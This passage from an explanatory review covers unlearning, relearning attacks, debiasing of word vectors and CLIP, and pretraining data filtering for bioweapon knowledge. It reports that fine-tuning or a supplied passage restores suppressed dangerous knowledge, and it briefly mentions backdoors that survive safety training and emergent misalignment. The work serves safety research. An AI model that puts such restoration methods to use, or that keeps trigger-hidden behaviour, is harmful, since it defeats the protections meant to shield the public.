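The type of further training matters, though. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a small model from producing a secret. Training on the secret restored it within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited. After 50 steps of training that didn't involve the secret, the edited model still gave it a probability below 0.3%. This kind of suppression might be enough to prevent unrelated training from restoring the secret by accident, but it offers almost no protection against someone who has the secret and wants the model to repeat it, though that would be an unusual goal.

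High scores on unlearning tests don't guarantee better protection. In *BLADE* (2026), a new method scored 0.97 out of 1 on one such test, compared with 0.83 for the next best of eight methods. But its performance still dropped after one pass of training on the forgotten material.

Even if a model resists relearning, unlearning may not have succeeded. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tried to restore forgotten knowledge in 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. A relearning test therefore also needs to check that the model's other abilities are intact.

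*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress with an addition to an existing unlearning method. Among models that had forgotten equally much before the attack, those trained with the addition relearned less on both datasets tested this way.

Unlearning can also fail by making a model forget too much. The unlearned model should match one that never saw the material, which would still make guesses. Suppose that model would give each of 100 plausible founding years a probability of 1%. If unlearning pushes the true year down to 0.0001%, its unusually low probability points to the answer. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with one retrained without the material. On a standard test, methods that push down the probability of unwanted text produced models at a distance of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model, compared with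 about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the original distribution.

A more drastic approach is to train a new model from random parameters on the outputs of the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) argues that this makes unlearning more robust, which makes sense because the new model can copy the old one's behavior without inheriting its hidden information. But the researchers gave the new model as many updates as the original had in pretraining, so the method saves little computing. Subliminal learning is another reason for some caution, since a student model can pick up a preference that its teacher's visible answers never mention.

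### Editing internal representations

A developer can also try to find and remove the part of a representation that carries a bias. Researchers first did this with word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. An influential 2016 method subtracted the direction from "she" to "he" from the vector of every word that should be neutral, the same operation that later researchers proposed for toxicity. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and the vectors still performed well on standard tests.

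Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction leaves most of the similarities between words unchanged. When a program sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups, 92.5% of the words were grouped according to their original gender associations, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words correctly predicted the original association of 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% for untreated vectors.

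A second method changed how the vectors were trained instead of editing them afterwards. It left even more bias in place, with the gender association of 96.5% of words still predictable. Both methods defined bias as closeness to the gender direction, so both succeeded by their own measure. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for sorting job applications could still learn to favour men by picking up on words that men tend to write.

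Completely erasing a stereotype from a word's vector might not be desirable. The stereotype of "nurse" can be predicted partly from the word's connection with hospitals and caring for people, so a vector that removed every clue to the stereotype might also represent what nurses do poorly.

Researchers later applied the idea to vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and text in a shared space, letting users search for images with words. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) found that removing a direction alone did not improve its results, and added a correction for errors in estimating it. According to *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024), this method and another reduced bias substantially but greatly damaged general performance.

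Removing one bias can also make another worse. MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* gives the example of a model that retrieves pictures of hospital staff, where removing racial bias could increase gender bias. Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector for a search phrase has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along a race direction, 0.3 along a gender direction and 0.74 along everything else. Removing the race component shortens the vector to 0.8. CLIP compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, so the gender component now counts as 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, which is a quarter more than before.

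Researchers at MIT, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Google developed WRING, which rotates the relevant coordinates instead of deleting them. A rotation doesn't shorten a vector, so it can leave the other components unchanged. MIT News reports that WRING significantly reduced the target bias without increasing others, though so far it works mainly for CLIP models. It requires no further training and leaves the original parameters in place, which is convenient for a hospital that runs its own software but also lets anyone with a copy of the model skip the correction.

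*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a test for image classifiers that needs no retraining. It takes the original model's internal features for a forgotten class and inserts them into the unlearned model. If the later layers then recognise the class, unlearning had not disabled those layers. The test can't show that the earlier layers still produce the features, because it supplies them from the original model.

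### Leaving the material out

The most reliable way to remove the effect from Norman would have been to train a new captioner without the captions about deaths. For a large language model, that means repeating pretraining, so developers have a strong reason to decide what to leave out before pretraining begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics, with no apparent loss of other abilities.

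The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Other researchers had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

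This result also helps interpret relearning tests. Deeb and Roger point out that the speed of relearning means little unless we know how long a model would take to learn the same facts for the first time. Filtered models can provide that comparison. If an unlearned model regains a subject in 100 steps and a filtered model still hasn't learned it after 10,000, the unlearned model was almost certainly not learning from scratch.

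Filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if a chatbot could search the web. Circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal activity on harmful subjects. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and such a passage at once. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

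Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one such filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it removed was relevant. The paper discusses an alternative that confines what a model learns from flagged documents to a set of parameters that the developer can later delete. Those parameters may also absorb some of the influence of dangerous documents that the filter missed.

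### Facts, habits and triggers

Filtering works much less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining project and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models more resistant to retraining. Li and colleagues found that toxic training data can make toxicity easier to correct later, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to habits like toxicity and not to technical facts.

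A model's political stance is probably more like a habit than a fact. Deleting a few thousand documents would not remove its support for the welfare state, because the reasons for that support appear in novels, news reports and arguments about other subjects. But changing the model's answers may be fairly easy, because people discuss the welfare state in ordinary language and a developer can write examples that cover most of the ways a user might ask about it.

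Training on good examples works best when the examples cover the situations where the unwanted behaviour appears. Emergent misalignment shows up in everyday questions, so a small amount of good everyday advice can suppress most of it. A backdoor appears only with its trigger, and a prejudice about dialect appears only when someone writes in that dialect. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger or doesn't test the dialect will leave the corresponding behaviour in place, even as the model's ordinary answers improve.
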